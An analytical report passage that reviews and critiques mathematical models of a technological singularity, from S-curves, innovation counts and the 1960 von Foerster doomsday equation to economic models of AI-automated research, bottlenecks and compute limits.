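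Theodore Modis, the physicist and forecaster on whom Lahoz-Beltra relied, argues more generally in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that every natural process that grows exponentially is following an S-curve. Kurzweil calls the point at which exponential growth starts to look explosive the "knee". In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), Modis places the knee no higher than about 13% of the way to the curve's ceiling. At that point a logistic curve is 13% below the exponential it first followed, so the slowdown is just becoming noticeable. If the world is at the knee now, the growing quantity can still increase by a factor of about 1/0.13, or just under eight, which Modis rounds to one order of magnitude.

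The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the assumption that the world is at the knee of an S-curve. A pure exponential has no knee, because it grows by the same percentage everywhere, and where it seems to shoot up depends on the scale of the graph. If the knee is defined as the point where growth starts to deviate from the exponential, that definition assumes a ceiling, and placing the present at the knee assumes how high the ceiling is. A factor of ten is also not much in computing, since it takes five years at one doubling every 18 months.

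Dolgonosov's picture of repeated breakthroughs suggests another problem with Modis's argument. Each technology may follow its own S-curve, with a new one taking over as the old one flattens, so the total can keep growing even though each curve eventually levels off. Modis would need to show that the whole sequence has a ceiling, which S-curves for separate technologies cannot do.

In 2002 Modis combined lists of turning points in the history of the universe from thirteen sources, including himself, into 28 milestones meant to cover the whole sequence. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, a logistic curve fitted to these milestones put the peak of change at around 1990. Kurzweil used the same milestones as evidence of acceleration.

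In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) returns to the milestones after twenty years. He argues that complexity rises and then falls as a closed system approaches equilibrium, and that the world is now at the maximum. He writes that the exponential trend would have produced five new milestones by the time of writing, but that nobody has observed any. His own curve puts the next two at around 2033 and 2078.

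This is better evidence than the S-curve argument because it tests the exponential against data that were not used to fit it, and the exponential failed. But the result depends on which events count as milestones, and someone who included the internet or recent AI would get a different one. Modis defines a milestone as a break in historical perspective, which people usually recognise only long afterwards, and he is one of the judges. The 2033 forecast would be a fair test only if he stated in advance what qualifies and let other people do the counting.

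Modis also argues that society restrains trends that run out of control, as it did with deadly car accidents, AIDS and overpopulation. He suggests that opponents of nuclear energy in the 1980s may have been reacting to how fast it was growing. Society might well restrain AI in the same way, but that would be deliberate prevention rather than a limit on growth. Most of his examples are also harms that nearly everyone wanted to reduce, whereas many companies and governments want faster technology.

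### Fewer inventions per head

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a United States Navy weapons centre, argued that the slowdown began in the nineteenth century. He took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology, divided the number in each year by the world's population, and fitted a bell curve, adjusted for population growth. The rate peaks in 1873 and then falls. He calls the total number of events under the curve, past and future, the economic limit of technology, beyond which further inventions are possible but not worth their cost. He estimated that the world had reached 85% of this limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

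He argued that if technology had no limit, inventions per head should rise exponentially, since people would have more and more technology to build on, but he found that they fell. As a second check, he divided the number of patents granted to United States residents by the country's population and found that this rate peaked in 1916.

Huebner's data count against exponential growth in inventions per head, but they do not establish that technology has a limit. If the world produced 40 important inventions every year forever, technology would never reach a limit, yet inventions per head would fall whenever the population grew. His results include a limit because he fitted a bell curve, and the area under a bell curve is finite whatever the data.

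Huebner's figures also imply that the total number of inventions rose while the number per person fell. Multiplying his fitted rate per person by the world's population at the time gives about 22 events a year in 1873, the supposed peak, and almost twice as many, about 41, in 1980. He acknowledges that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth. Economists study a decline in the productivity of research that is similar to this fall in output per person.

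*Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) collected replies from several futurists. Kurzweil called Huebner's list of events arbitrary. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler preferred to track capabilities such as transport speed and the cost of computation, and noted that only some had grown exponentially. Kurzweil's objection is only partly right, because the list reflects more than one editor's taste. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, the researcher Woodley found in 2012 that Huebner's numbers correlate at 0.865 with those in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*, which Murray compiled for a different purpose. But historians may share blind spots, particularly about recent work whose importance is not yet clear, and agreement between their lists would not reveal them.

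Patent counts do not depend on historians' judgement, but changes in patent law distort them. They also fit a bell curve badly. Reason (2005) reported that patents per head in the United States fell by half between 1915 and 1985, then recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999. Huebner mentions the upswing but still considers the series closer to a bell curve than to an exponential. Worldwide patent applications rose 4.9% in 2024, several times faster than the population, so applications per head also rose.

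In 2024, Huebner's curve also drops below the highest rate of the Dark Ages, three events a year per billion people. Huebner told Adler he was not predicting a new dark age, though newspaper-style summaries make it sound as if he was. Because the population is much larger, even that rate means far more inventions than in medieval times. Modis, who reviewed the paper in *Discussion of Huebner Article* (2005), took a middle position in Adler's article. He expected a long, slow decline in the rate of change, with as much change still ahead as had already happened.

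John Smart, who ran a think tank on accelerating change, objected that progress was moving into computation that people no longer notice. A modern car, for instance, depends on a great deal of automated design and supply-chain planning that no history book lists. Huebner answered that it does not matter whether people or machines innovate, and that anything historians of technology miss is probably minor. But many small improvements can add up to a large one, even if none is important enough to list on its own.

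Huebner wrote in the same paper that the decline in innovation might reflect the limits of the human brain rather than of technology. He named artificial intelligence among the inventions that could raise the rate again.

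## The view that history's accelerating trend leads to a turning point

Over thousands of years, the growth of the human population and economy has mostly sped up. Some modellers treat this acceleration as the main fact to explain. They fit hyperbolic curves to population, world output or lists of great events, and calculate the date when the curve reaches infinity. Their dates run from 1981 to 2106, and they disagree about what should happen then. The most famous date, November 13, 2026, has already passed. According to Ámbito's *Las predicciones apocalípticas tienen valor, incluso cuando se equivocan* (2026), researchers marked it with a conference in Vienna on the value of such predictions.

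### An infinite population by Friday the 13th

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated that the world's population would approach infinity on that day if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years. They worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, and started from the simplest equation for a population of N people:

dN/dt = a·N

If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists often assume that a falls as N rises, because animals in a crowded place compete for food, and the result is logistic growth. This works well for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and colleagues made the opposite assumption for people. Because people communicate, they can form coalitions, until humanity as a whole acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population then copes better with hazards and produces more, so a rises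 with N:

a = a0·N^(1/k)

Putting this into the first equation gives dN/dt = a0·N^(1 + 1/k). This is the general equation dA/dt = kA^r from the first section, with population as A and a feedback exponent r of 1 + 1/k (the k here is a different constant). Its solution reaches infinity at a date t0:

N = K/(t0 − t)^k

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the three constants that fitted best. The results were t0 = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, K = 1.79 × 10^11, and k = 0.990, give or take 0.009. So the formula is:

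N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

Because k is so close to 1, r is about 2, and each doubling of the population takes half the time left before t0.

The data influenced the result more here than in Dolgonosov's model, which simply assumes an exponent of 2. The estimates could have given a very large k, which would have meant ordinary exponential growth. But with any positive k, the growth rate cannot fall as the population rises, so the formula could not have predicted a slowdown.

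They supported the date with a thought experiment. Using the equation and the population figures of their times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They estimated their own error at about ten years. They also ran the formula backwards for fun, which placed the first human (N = 1) about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

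Sources disagree about how seriously von Foerster and his colleagues meant the date, which was his birthday. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in it and expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep the population within bounds. But according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), he and his colleagues defended both the mathematics and the conclusions when demographers and mathematicians wrote to *Science* to call their paper "ridiculous". The paper supports Rocha on the main point, since it ends by proposing that people avoid doomsday by building a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level.

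### Thirty good years, then a miss

The table compares the formula with United Nations population estimates, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

The margin of 5.5 years makes little difference. If the population reached infinity in 2032 instead and the other constants stayed the same, about 33 billion people would be alive now.

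The economist Javier Birchenall, whose essay for *Science* is the subject of Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), found that the formula consistently beat conventional projections in the 1960s and 1970s, which were too low. This was a real out-of-sample test, but an easy one, because thirty years of data could not distinguish a hyperbolic curve from an exponential one. Three billion people in 1960, growing at a constant 2% a year, would have become 5.4 billion by 1990, which is closer to the actual population than the formula's 5.0 billion.

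Sources give different dates for the formula's failure. SciTechDaily says population began to fall behind it around 1993, while TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) says the link between population size and growth first weakened in the mid-1960s. These can both be right, because the first date refers to total population and the second to its growth rate. The formula requires a growth rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which is 1.5% in 1960, 1.9% in 1975, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. The real rate was above 2% in the 1960s and below 1% by 2020, according to Mediafax's *Sfârșitul lumii, calculat pentru vineri, 13 noiembrie 2026* (2026).

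So the population grew faster than the formula required at first, and its total stayed ahead of the formula's until the early 1990s. By 1993 the formula needed growth of 2.9% a year, and the real rate was about half that. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the model was working for nearly two decades after its mechanism had stopped. Anyone who judges a model of technology by a running total, such as all the patents ever filed, risks the same mistake.

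### Why more people once meant faster growth

Von Foerster and colleagues said little about how coalitions raise the growth rate. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) by combining two old ideas: technology limits how many people the land can feed, and more people invent more technology.

The argument takes three steps. Suppose that output Y depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land X:

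Y = A·p^α·X^(1−α)

The parameter α lies between 0 and 1. Output per person is then A·(X/p)^(1−α), which falls as the land gets more crowded. If people have more than they need to live on, more children survive and the population grows, and if they have less, it shrinks. It therefore settles where output per person equals the subsistence level, m:

p = X·(A/m)^(1/(1−α))

Better technology lets the land feed more people, and the population grows until everyone is back at subsistence. If α is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so a 1% improvement in technology allows about 2% more people.

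The other link runs from people to ideas. A plough or a number system costs the same to invent however many people go on to use it, and economists call such goods nonrival. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can copy it, then the percentage growth of technology is proportional to the population:

dA/dt = g·p·A

Here g stands for how inventive people are. The last step joins the two. By the formula for p, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology in percentage terms, so:

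dp/dt = (g/(1−α))·p²

This is the general equation with r = 2, almost exactly the exponent that von Foerster and colleagues found in the data. If a population of one billion grows by 0.5% a year, it will grow by 1% a year when it reaches two billion and by 2% when it reaches four billion. The two-equation model in the first section, in which population stays near the ceiling set by technology, works the same way.

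Kremer tested the prediction by comparing growth rates with population levels from one million BC to 1990, and found them roughly proportional over most of that time. He also used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted, the rising sea cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa, so none of them could borrow the others' inventions. If his theory is right, the regions that started with the most people should have advanced the fastest. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania.

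The natural experiment is clever because it does not rely on a curve fitted to a single history. But it has only a handful of cases, and Eurasia also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, which would have put it first anyway. The long population series also has weaknesses. Hanson (2000) points out that the oldest population figures, which Kremer used, are given without sources. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, finds that growth since 10,000 BCE was exponential at first and became hyperbolic only around 1700, on a curve that reaches infinity in 2030.

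### How the loop broke

The link from ideas to population growth broke in the twentieth century. Richer families used to have more surviving children, and now they have fewer. Demographers call the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition.

Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, sets out an explanation by the economist Oded Galor. Parents care about their own consumption, c, the number of children they have, n, and what each child will earn, w. Galor expresses their satisfaction as:

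u = c^γ·(n·w)^(1−γ)

The parameter γ is the weight parents give to their own consumption. Because n and w are multiplied together, parents value two children as much as one child who will earn twice as much as each of them, and they choose whichever is cheaper. When technology changes slowly, schooling adds little to a child's earnings, so parents have many children to work the land. When it changes quickly, schooling adds more, so they have fewer children and educate them better.

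If Galor is right, accelerating technological change ended the population boom by raising the value of education, which made large families expensive. Population growth then slowed just when the formula predicted it would take off. According to TechSpot, fertility in developed countries had fallen below replacement level by the 1980s. Mediafax reports a United Nations projection that world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly.

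Kremer accounted for the transition in a fuller version of his model, in which population growth can fall once incomes are high enough. Recent data still count against the simple version. TechSpot reports that adding United Nations figures up to 2023 weakens the association between population and growth. The new observations cover a tiny part of a million years, but they include the largest populations ever, for which the theory predicts the fastest growth.

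The other link, from people to ideas, may well still hold. If the population stays constant, dA/dt = g·p·A has r = 1, and technology grows exponentially. An end to population growth would therefore remove the mathematical singularity without stopping progress. By this equation, technology should now be improving at a higher percentage rate than ever, because more people are alive than ever, but it's doubtful that it is. Huebner counted a fall in inventions per head, which suggests that g has gone down, though better schooling should have raised it. A shrinking population would slow technology further, unless something other than people began to supply ideas.

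### Milestones in place of people

Modellers have also fitted hyperbolic curves to series other than population. In the early 2000s, the Russian physicist Alexander Panov listed 20 turning points in the history of life and humanity, from the origin of life four billion years ago to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. He found that the gaps between them shrink by a factor of about 2.67 each time. Gaps that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2, so the turning points converge on a particular date, which Panov calculated as 2004.

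Andrey Korotayev, whose work on population and technology Sandberg reviewed, repeated the exercise with a different method. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, divided one by the number of years between milestones to get a rate of milestones per year, y. He then fitted a curve to the list by Modis that Kurzweil had used, and got:

y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

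Kurzweil describes this acceleration as exponential. Korotayev replies that an exponential curve never reaches infinity, and that a hyperbolic curve fits far better, explaining 99.9% of the variation. For Panov's list he found nearly the same equation, which reaches infinity in 2027. He thought the agreement remarkable because Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work and shared no sources.

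But the agreement could have a more mundane explanation, because any list in which each event is about half as old as the one before would produce it. Suppose someone lists events that happened 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. The gaps are 500, 250 and 125 years, so the rate at the first event is 1/500, or 2/1,000, and the rate at the second is 1/250, or 2/500. At every event, the rate is 2 divided by the event's age. This is Korotayev's equation with nearly the same constant, and the rate becomes infinite at the moment the person made the list. In Modis's list, each milestone is on average a little less than half as old as its predecessor.

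People remember recent events in finer detail than distant ones, so it is easy to produce a list of milestones that seems to accelerate by accident. Two authors with this habit would arrive at the same curve even if they chose different events. Something close to this happened with Modis and Panov, whose lists, Korotayev notes, barely correspond between about 400 million and 150,000 years ago. He had serious doubts about how they selected and dated their milestones, and says that only the match between their equations overcame those doubts. The match should not have reassured him so much, because the shared habit could have produced it.

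The equation also predicts between four and five new milestones from 2000 to the start of 2026, but Modis counts none.

### One curve, four expectations

This would not surprise Korotayev, who doesn't expect a take-off. He takes the date at which the curve reaches infinity as a sign that the acceleration must end around then, and thinks it began to end in about 1973, when population and world output stopped growing hyperbolically. From then on, he expects the pace of change to slow. Sergey Grinchenko, another Russian researcher, had already put the singularity in 1981 and treated the years after it as a period of deceleration. Panov, too, later studied the slowdown of science and technology.

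Korotayev supports this reading by linking milestones to population. He cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that the population grew about 2.5- to 2.8-fold between one turning point and the next, roughly the factor by which the intervals between turning points shrank. It follows that on a hyperbolic path the rate of milestones is proportional to the number of people, so if one departs from that path, the other should too.

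Taken literally, the relation implies that the next turning point would need a population of at least 13.5 billion, 2.5 times the roughly 5.4 billion people alive in 1991, the date of Panov's last turning point. The United Nations expects the population never to exceed 10.3 billion, so human history would have no more turning points. It's more likely that the relation stopped holding when population growth stopped following technology. In that case, the slowdown in population growth is weak evidence for a slowdown in technology, and Korotayev has to rely on direct measures such as economic growth and Huebner's counts.

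Korotayev, Leonid Grinin and Anton Grinin later fitted the same kind of curve to technological transitions alone, going back to 40,000 BCE. In *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth* (2020), they put the singularity in 2106. They expect technological growth to speed up strongly again in the coming decades and to slow down only as that date approaches. The method and some of the researchers were the same as before, so the choice of events alone moved the turning point by almost 80 years.

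Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who study crashes in physical and financial systems, expect the accelerating trend to end in an abrupt change to a new kind of growth. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (2001), they fitted population, world output and stock-market indices with curves that rise towards infinity at a finite date, some with oscillations that get faster as the date approaches. They estimated a common date of 2052, give or take ten years. They interpret this singularity as the change to a new kind of growth, and they think the peak in population growth around 1970 shows that the change has begun.

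This is a sensible way to interpret an infinity, since actual growth must depart from the curve before the curve becomes infinite, but it makes the theory hard to test. If a slowdown 80 years early counts as the start of the transition, no population figure between now and 2052 could be evidence against the date. Their margin, 2042 to 2062, also does not overlap with the 2021 to 2032 of von Foerster and colleagues, although both rest partly on the same population history. Each margin includes only the scatter of the data around one chosen formula, not the much larger doubt about whether the formula is right.

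David Roodman dealt with part of this problem by building chance into the equation. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he modelled gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Output in his model grows according to a feedback exponent, r, which he estimates from the data at roughly 1.5, and random shocks push output up or down. The model therefore produces a distribution of futures. The shocks are independent of one another, which Roodman acknowledges as a limitation, since real disturbances can push growth in the same direction for many years. Output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of his simulated futures, and almost none avoid it altogether.

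He also tested the model by fitting it to history up to a certain date, predicting the next observation, and repeating this along the series. Growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicted from earlier data, and growth in recent decades has been slower. These opposite errors suggest that the shocks in his equation are too mild or too short-lived to match real history. If so, the true range of dates is wider than the one he calculated.

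Roodman does not expect infinite output either. When he adds exhaustible natural resources to his model, the explosion turns into a collapse, and he concludes that the human system is unstable. Naudé is more pessimistic and compares growth since the Industrial Revolution to a cancer that kills its host. Of the three, only Kurzweil expects the take-off itself, by 2045.

| Modeller | Data | Curve | Date |
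|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 24 population estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958 | Hyperbolic, r ≈ 2 | 2026.87 ± 5.5 years |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population, world output, stock indices | Accelerating power law, some with oscillations | 2052 ± 10 years |
| Panov | 20 turning points since the origin of life | Gaps that shrink 2.67-fold | 2004 |
| Korotayev | Panov's list; Modis's 27 milestones | Rate of milestones hyperbolic | 2027; 2029 |
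| Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev | Technological transitions since 40,000 BCE | Rate of transitions hyperbolic | 2106 |
| Roodman | World output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | r ≈ 1.5, with random shocks | Median 2047 |

Panov and Korotayev used the same list but got dates for the turning point that were 23 years apart. On a graph that covers four billion years, 23 years is too small to see, so a nearly perfect fit to the whole curve gives very little information about its end.

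### What the missed date refutes

The 2026 forecast failed, which refutes the extrapolation of population. Von Foerster and colleagues had predicted this outcome only if past growth continued, which it didn't. According to SciTechDaily, the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, almost exactly the cut von Foerster's group had recommended. Most of the fall came from the choices of individual families rather than a single worldwide control mechanism, although some governments pushed hard to lower birth rates.

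Birchenall thinks their mistake was to treat the conditions of their own time as permanent. He adds that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated the growth of the Neolithic period would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Long accelerations have stalled before, but that one later resumed, so people should be cautious about announcing that the current one has ended for good.

The miss also weakens forecasts for world output, because output stopped growing hyperbolically at about the same time as population. On a smooth curve with r = 1.5, the growth rate is 2 divided by the number of years left until output becomes infinite. An economy on course to reach that point in 2047 would now be growing by almost 10% a year, but the world economy grows by about 3%. The random shocks in Roodman's model could let output catch up late, so this doesn't rule out his median date, but growth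 would have to speed up a great deal and soon.

Good's argument about machine intelligence depends on machines being able to design better machines, and it would apply equally well in a world with a shrinking population. The missed date removes only one kind of support for a machine singularity, the claim that it must be near because history has been accelerating towards it. Kurzweil relies heavily on that claim, but Good and Vinge hardly use it.

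The missed forecast also doesn't support the view that limited resources will stop growth. The population curve now looks something like the S-curve that von Foerster and colleagues rejected for humans, but population growth slowed first in countries that were among the best fed in the world. A modeller who fitted a logistic equation to the curve would get its shape right, but would be wrong to interpret the ceiling as a shortage of food or land.

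## The view that automated research could restore accelerating growth

The feedback loop between people and ideas stopped because richer families chose to have fewer children. Several economists think AI could restart it. If machines can do research, better technology provides more researchers without requiring more births, and growth could accelerate again even while the population shrinks.

Feedback loops are common in technology. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes, for example, that better computer chips power better tools for designing chips. The existence of a loop therefore does little to show that growth will accelerate. The loop must also be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of research, and most of the disagreement is about whether it is.

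### A fixed research staff

Many of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In Ord's notation it is:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, represents duplicated effort. Two teams may make the same discovery, so doubling the number of researchers may not double the pace of research. With λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β, which is positive, represents ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

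If L is fixed, this is the general equation with a feedback exponent of 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology keeps improving but by a smaller percentage each year. With β = 0.5, the percentage growth rate halves every time technology quadruples. Kremer's simple model avoids this slowdown because it has λ = 1 and β = 0.

In Jones's equation, technology can grow steadily only if research labour keeps growing. If research labour grows at a constant percentage rate, technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Jones used this to explain past exponential growth, which he attributed to exponential population growth. If he is right and world population peaks in the 2080s, technological growth will eventually slow too, although countries can delay this by moving more people into research.

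### AI as the research staff

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Let C be the computing power available, and let A be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research it does with a given amount of computing power. The total research labour is then:

L = C·A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, the feedback exponent is r = 1 + λ − β. Automation adds the λ term, because better AI also means more researchers. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is larger than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if λ is smaller.

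The table shows two cases, both with λ = 0.5. In each, A starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year, which would multiply it by 2.7 in a year if the rate stayed constant.

| Year | β = 0.3, fixed human staff (r = 0.7) | β = 0.3, AI staff (r = 1.2) | β = 0.8, fixed human staff (r = 0.2) | β = 0.8, AI staff (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 12.9 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
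| 4 | 13.9 | 3,125 | 6.0 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 21 | infinite | 7.5 | 21 |
| 10 | 102 | – | 15.6 | 102 |

With β = 0.3, automation turns slowing growth into a mathematical singularity after five years. With β = 0.8, growth slows even though AI does all the research, but AI still becomes about 100 times more efficient in ten years, compared with 16 times with human researchers.

Computing power is unlikely to stay fixed. If it triples every year and β = 0.8, efficiency settles into growing about sixfold a year. If research relied instead on a human staff that tripled every year, efficiency would only double each year.

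Ord doubts that the infinity would follow even when λ exceeds β, because each cycle of the loop takes time. He also points out that A measures how efficiently AI does research, not how intelligent it is, so the equation describes an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

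*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the standard model for the opposite reason. In that model, only the total amount of research labour matters, which implausibly implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. The paper therefore tracks efficiency separately from capability, which it defines as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform. Running more copies of an AI that lacks a necessary skill may not help much, so an efficiency explosion could stall until capability catches up.

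A more basic objection is that today's AI models cannot improve themselves at all. In *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter point out that a language model's parameters are fixed once training ends, so it learns nothing from what it does afterwards. But for the loop to work, it is enough that an AI helps engineers train a better successor, which Ord explicitly counts as self-improvement.

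### From AI research to the whole economy

Kendiukhov's 2020 model contains only AI and the engineers who improve it. While the engineers are people, whose intelligence I is fixed, the AI's intelligence A grows exponentially (dA/dt = kIA). When AI reaches the human level, it takes over the engineering, so A replaces I and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA². In his illustration, people start out 100 times as intelligent as AI, and AI's intelligence doubles every 18 months. AI takes about ten years to catch up with people and just over two more to reach infinite intelligence.

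Kendiukhov does not treat this as a forecast, because estimates of the brain's computing power range over more than eleven orders of magnitude. Each extra factor of ten in the gap adds about five years to the first stage. The second stage takes two years whatever the gap, and it is this short only because the exponent is 2. In Jones's terms, Kendiukhov sets λ = 1 and β = 0, so researchers never duplicate each other's work and ideas never get harder to find. If growth continued smoothly into the second stage with r = 1.2 instead, that stage would last about 11 years.

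Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones also included the production of goods in their model, which divides all work into tasks that machines gradually take over. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), growth in that model can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but tasks that remain with people may hold growth back.

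Erdil and Besiroglu argue that a growing economy can build more machines but cannot easily produce more workers, so labour is probably the main limit on growth today. AI that replaced workers would remove this limit. In Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and think high confidence is unwarranted.

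In a review, Trammell and Korinek suggest that fully automating production would by itself dramatically raise the growth rate, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this rise but might not cause it alone.

The loops can also reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors whose discoveries help one another, and an economy that spends part of its output on further research. Suppose that a 1% improvement in either software or hardware speeds up research in its own sector by 0.6% and in the other by 0.5%. Neither sector can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, so growth accelerates.

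In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a mathematical singularity within six years. The six years start when software research is fully automated, so the result does not give a calendar date. In the model, the singularity does not require software research to be explosive on its own, so evidence of weak feedback in one sector does not refute the combined model.

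### Ideas that get harder to find

The standard objection to all these models is that research keeps getting less productive, as Nicholas Bloom and colleagues documented in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research to keep growing at the same rate.

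This is good evidence that β is positive, which means that a fixed staff of people could not produce accelerating growth. But if AI does the research, the question is whether β is larger than λ. For research on AI itself, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that training an equally capable model takes a third of the computing power. They assume that the research effort behind this also triples each year. Growth per unit of research therefore falls by two-thirds every year. Even so, λ/β, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, is about 1, the border between slowing and accelerating growth.

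Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this comparison of growth rates as the conventional test. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research effort that produced it, the feedback loop should produce explosive growth once AI does the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used a similar ratio in 2025 to measure the returns to software research. The method is simple, but it assumes that growth has been roughly steady and that AI labour will be as useful as the mix of people and computers that produced past gains.

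In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus tested economic data for signs of an approaching singularity, which he treated as a large acceleration in growth. Kendiukhov reports that the tests tended to show that it was not near. The economy has still not visibly accelerated. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. These results count against a singularity that is already under way in the wider economy. They provide much less evidence about a feedback loop inside a few AI companies, which could become strong before it had much effect on national statistics.

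### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a research project has ten steps that take a month each, and AI makes nine of them instantaneous. The project now takes one month instead of ten, and only speeding up the remaining step can shorten it further. Economists call that step a bottleneck or weak link.

Charles Jones, whose equation this report discusses, and Tonetti built a weak-link model of the American economy. They estimate that if automation had stopped at the tasks machines performed in 1950, there would have been essentially no productivity growth in private business from 1950 to 2023, even though those machines kept improving. Past growth depended on machines taking over new tasks, because productivity in those tasks then rose at the machines' pace rather than people's.

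In the model's projections, growth accelerates for at least 75 years and reaches at least 5% a year in every scenario. But the acceleration is slow, with output only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher in 2060.

They also compare three long-run outcomes. In one, income becomes infinite at a finite date. In another, people always perform a small set of tasks, and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them. The third lies in between. Output per person is very similar in all three for the next 75 years. If the model is right, economists could hardly tell from this century's data whether a mathematical singularity lies ahead.

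The timing is less certain than the argument about weak links. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks each industry had automated, and they warn that the numbers are very preliminary and likely to change. They also calibrate the model to past automation. Tractors and spreadsheets took decades to spread through the economy, but AI might take over research tasks much faster.

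Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. For example, automating 90% of the work makes a project at most ten times faster, while automating 99% makes it at most 100 times faster. This limit keeps rising as AI takes over the remaining tasks, but stops rising if some tasks permanently need a person. Economists cannot tell from past automation whether AI research contains such tasks.

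### Computing power for experiments

In the formula L = C·A, computing power is used only to run AI researchers. But researchers also need it to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

This can reverse the result. Suppose that research effort depends equally on AI labour and on computing power for experiments, E:

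R = (C·A)^0.5·E^0.5

If R replaces L in Jones's equation and E is fixed, the feedback exponent becomes 1 + λ/2 − β. In the case with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, it falls from 1.2 to 0.95, and the mathematical singularity disappears. If AI labour cannot replace experiments at all, the feedback is weaker still, because additional AI researchers would only wait for computer time.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace experiments at AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive and suggest that companies could give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results, although this would be expensive. Until someone does this or finds another good way to measure how well labour replaces experiments, both optimists and pessimists are guessing at one of the most important numbers in the model.

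Better algorithms may also need bigger computers to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithmic progress in the main stage of training produced a 2.5-fold gain each year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T, the computing power for training, multiplied by the smaller of T and A, the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms then raise capability only until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T² until someone builds a bigger computer.

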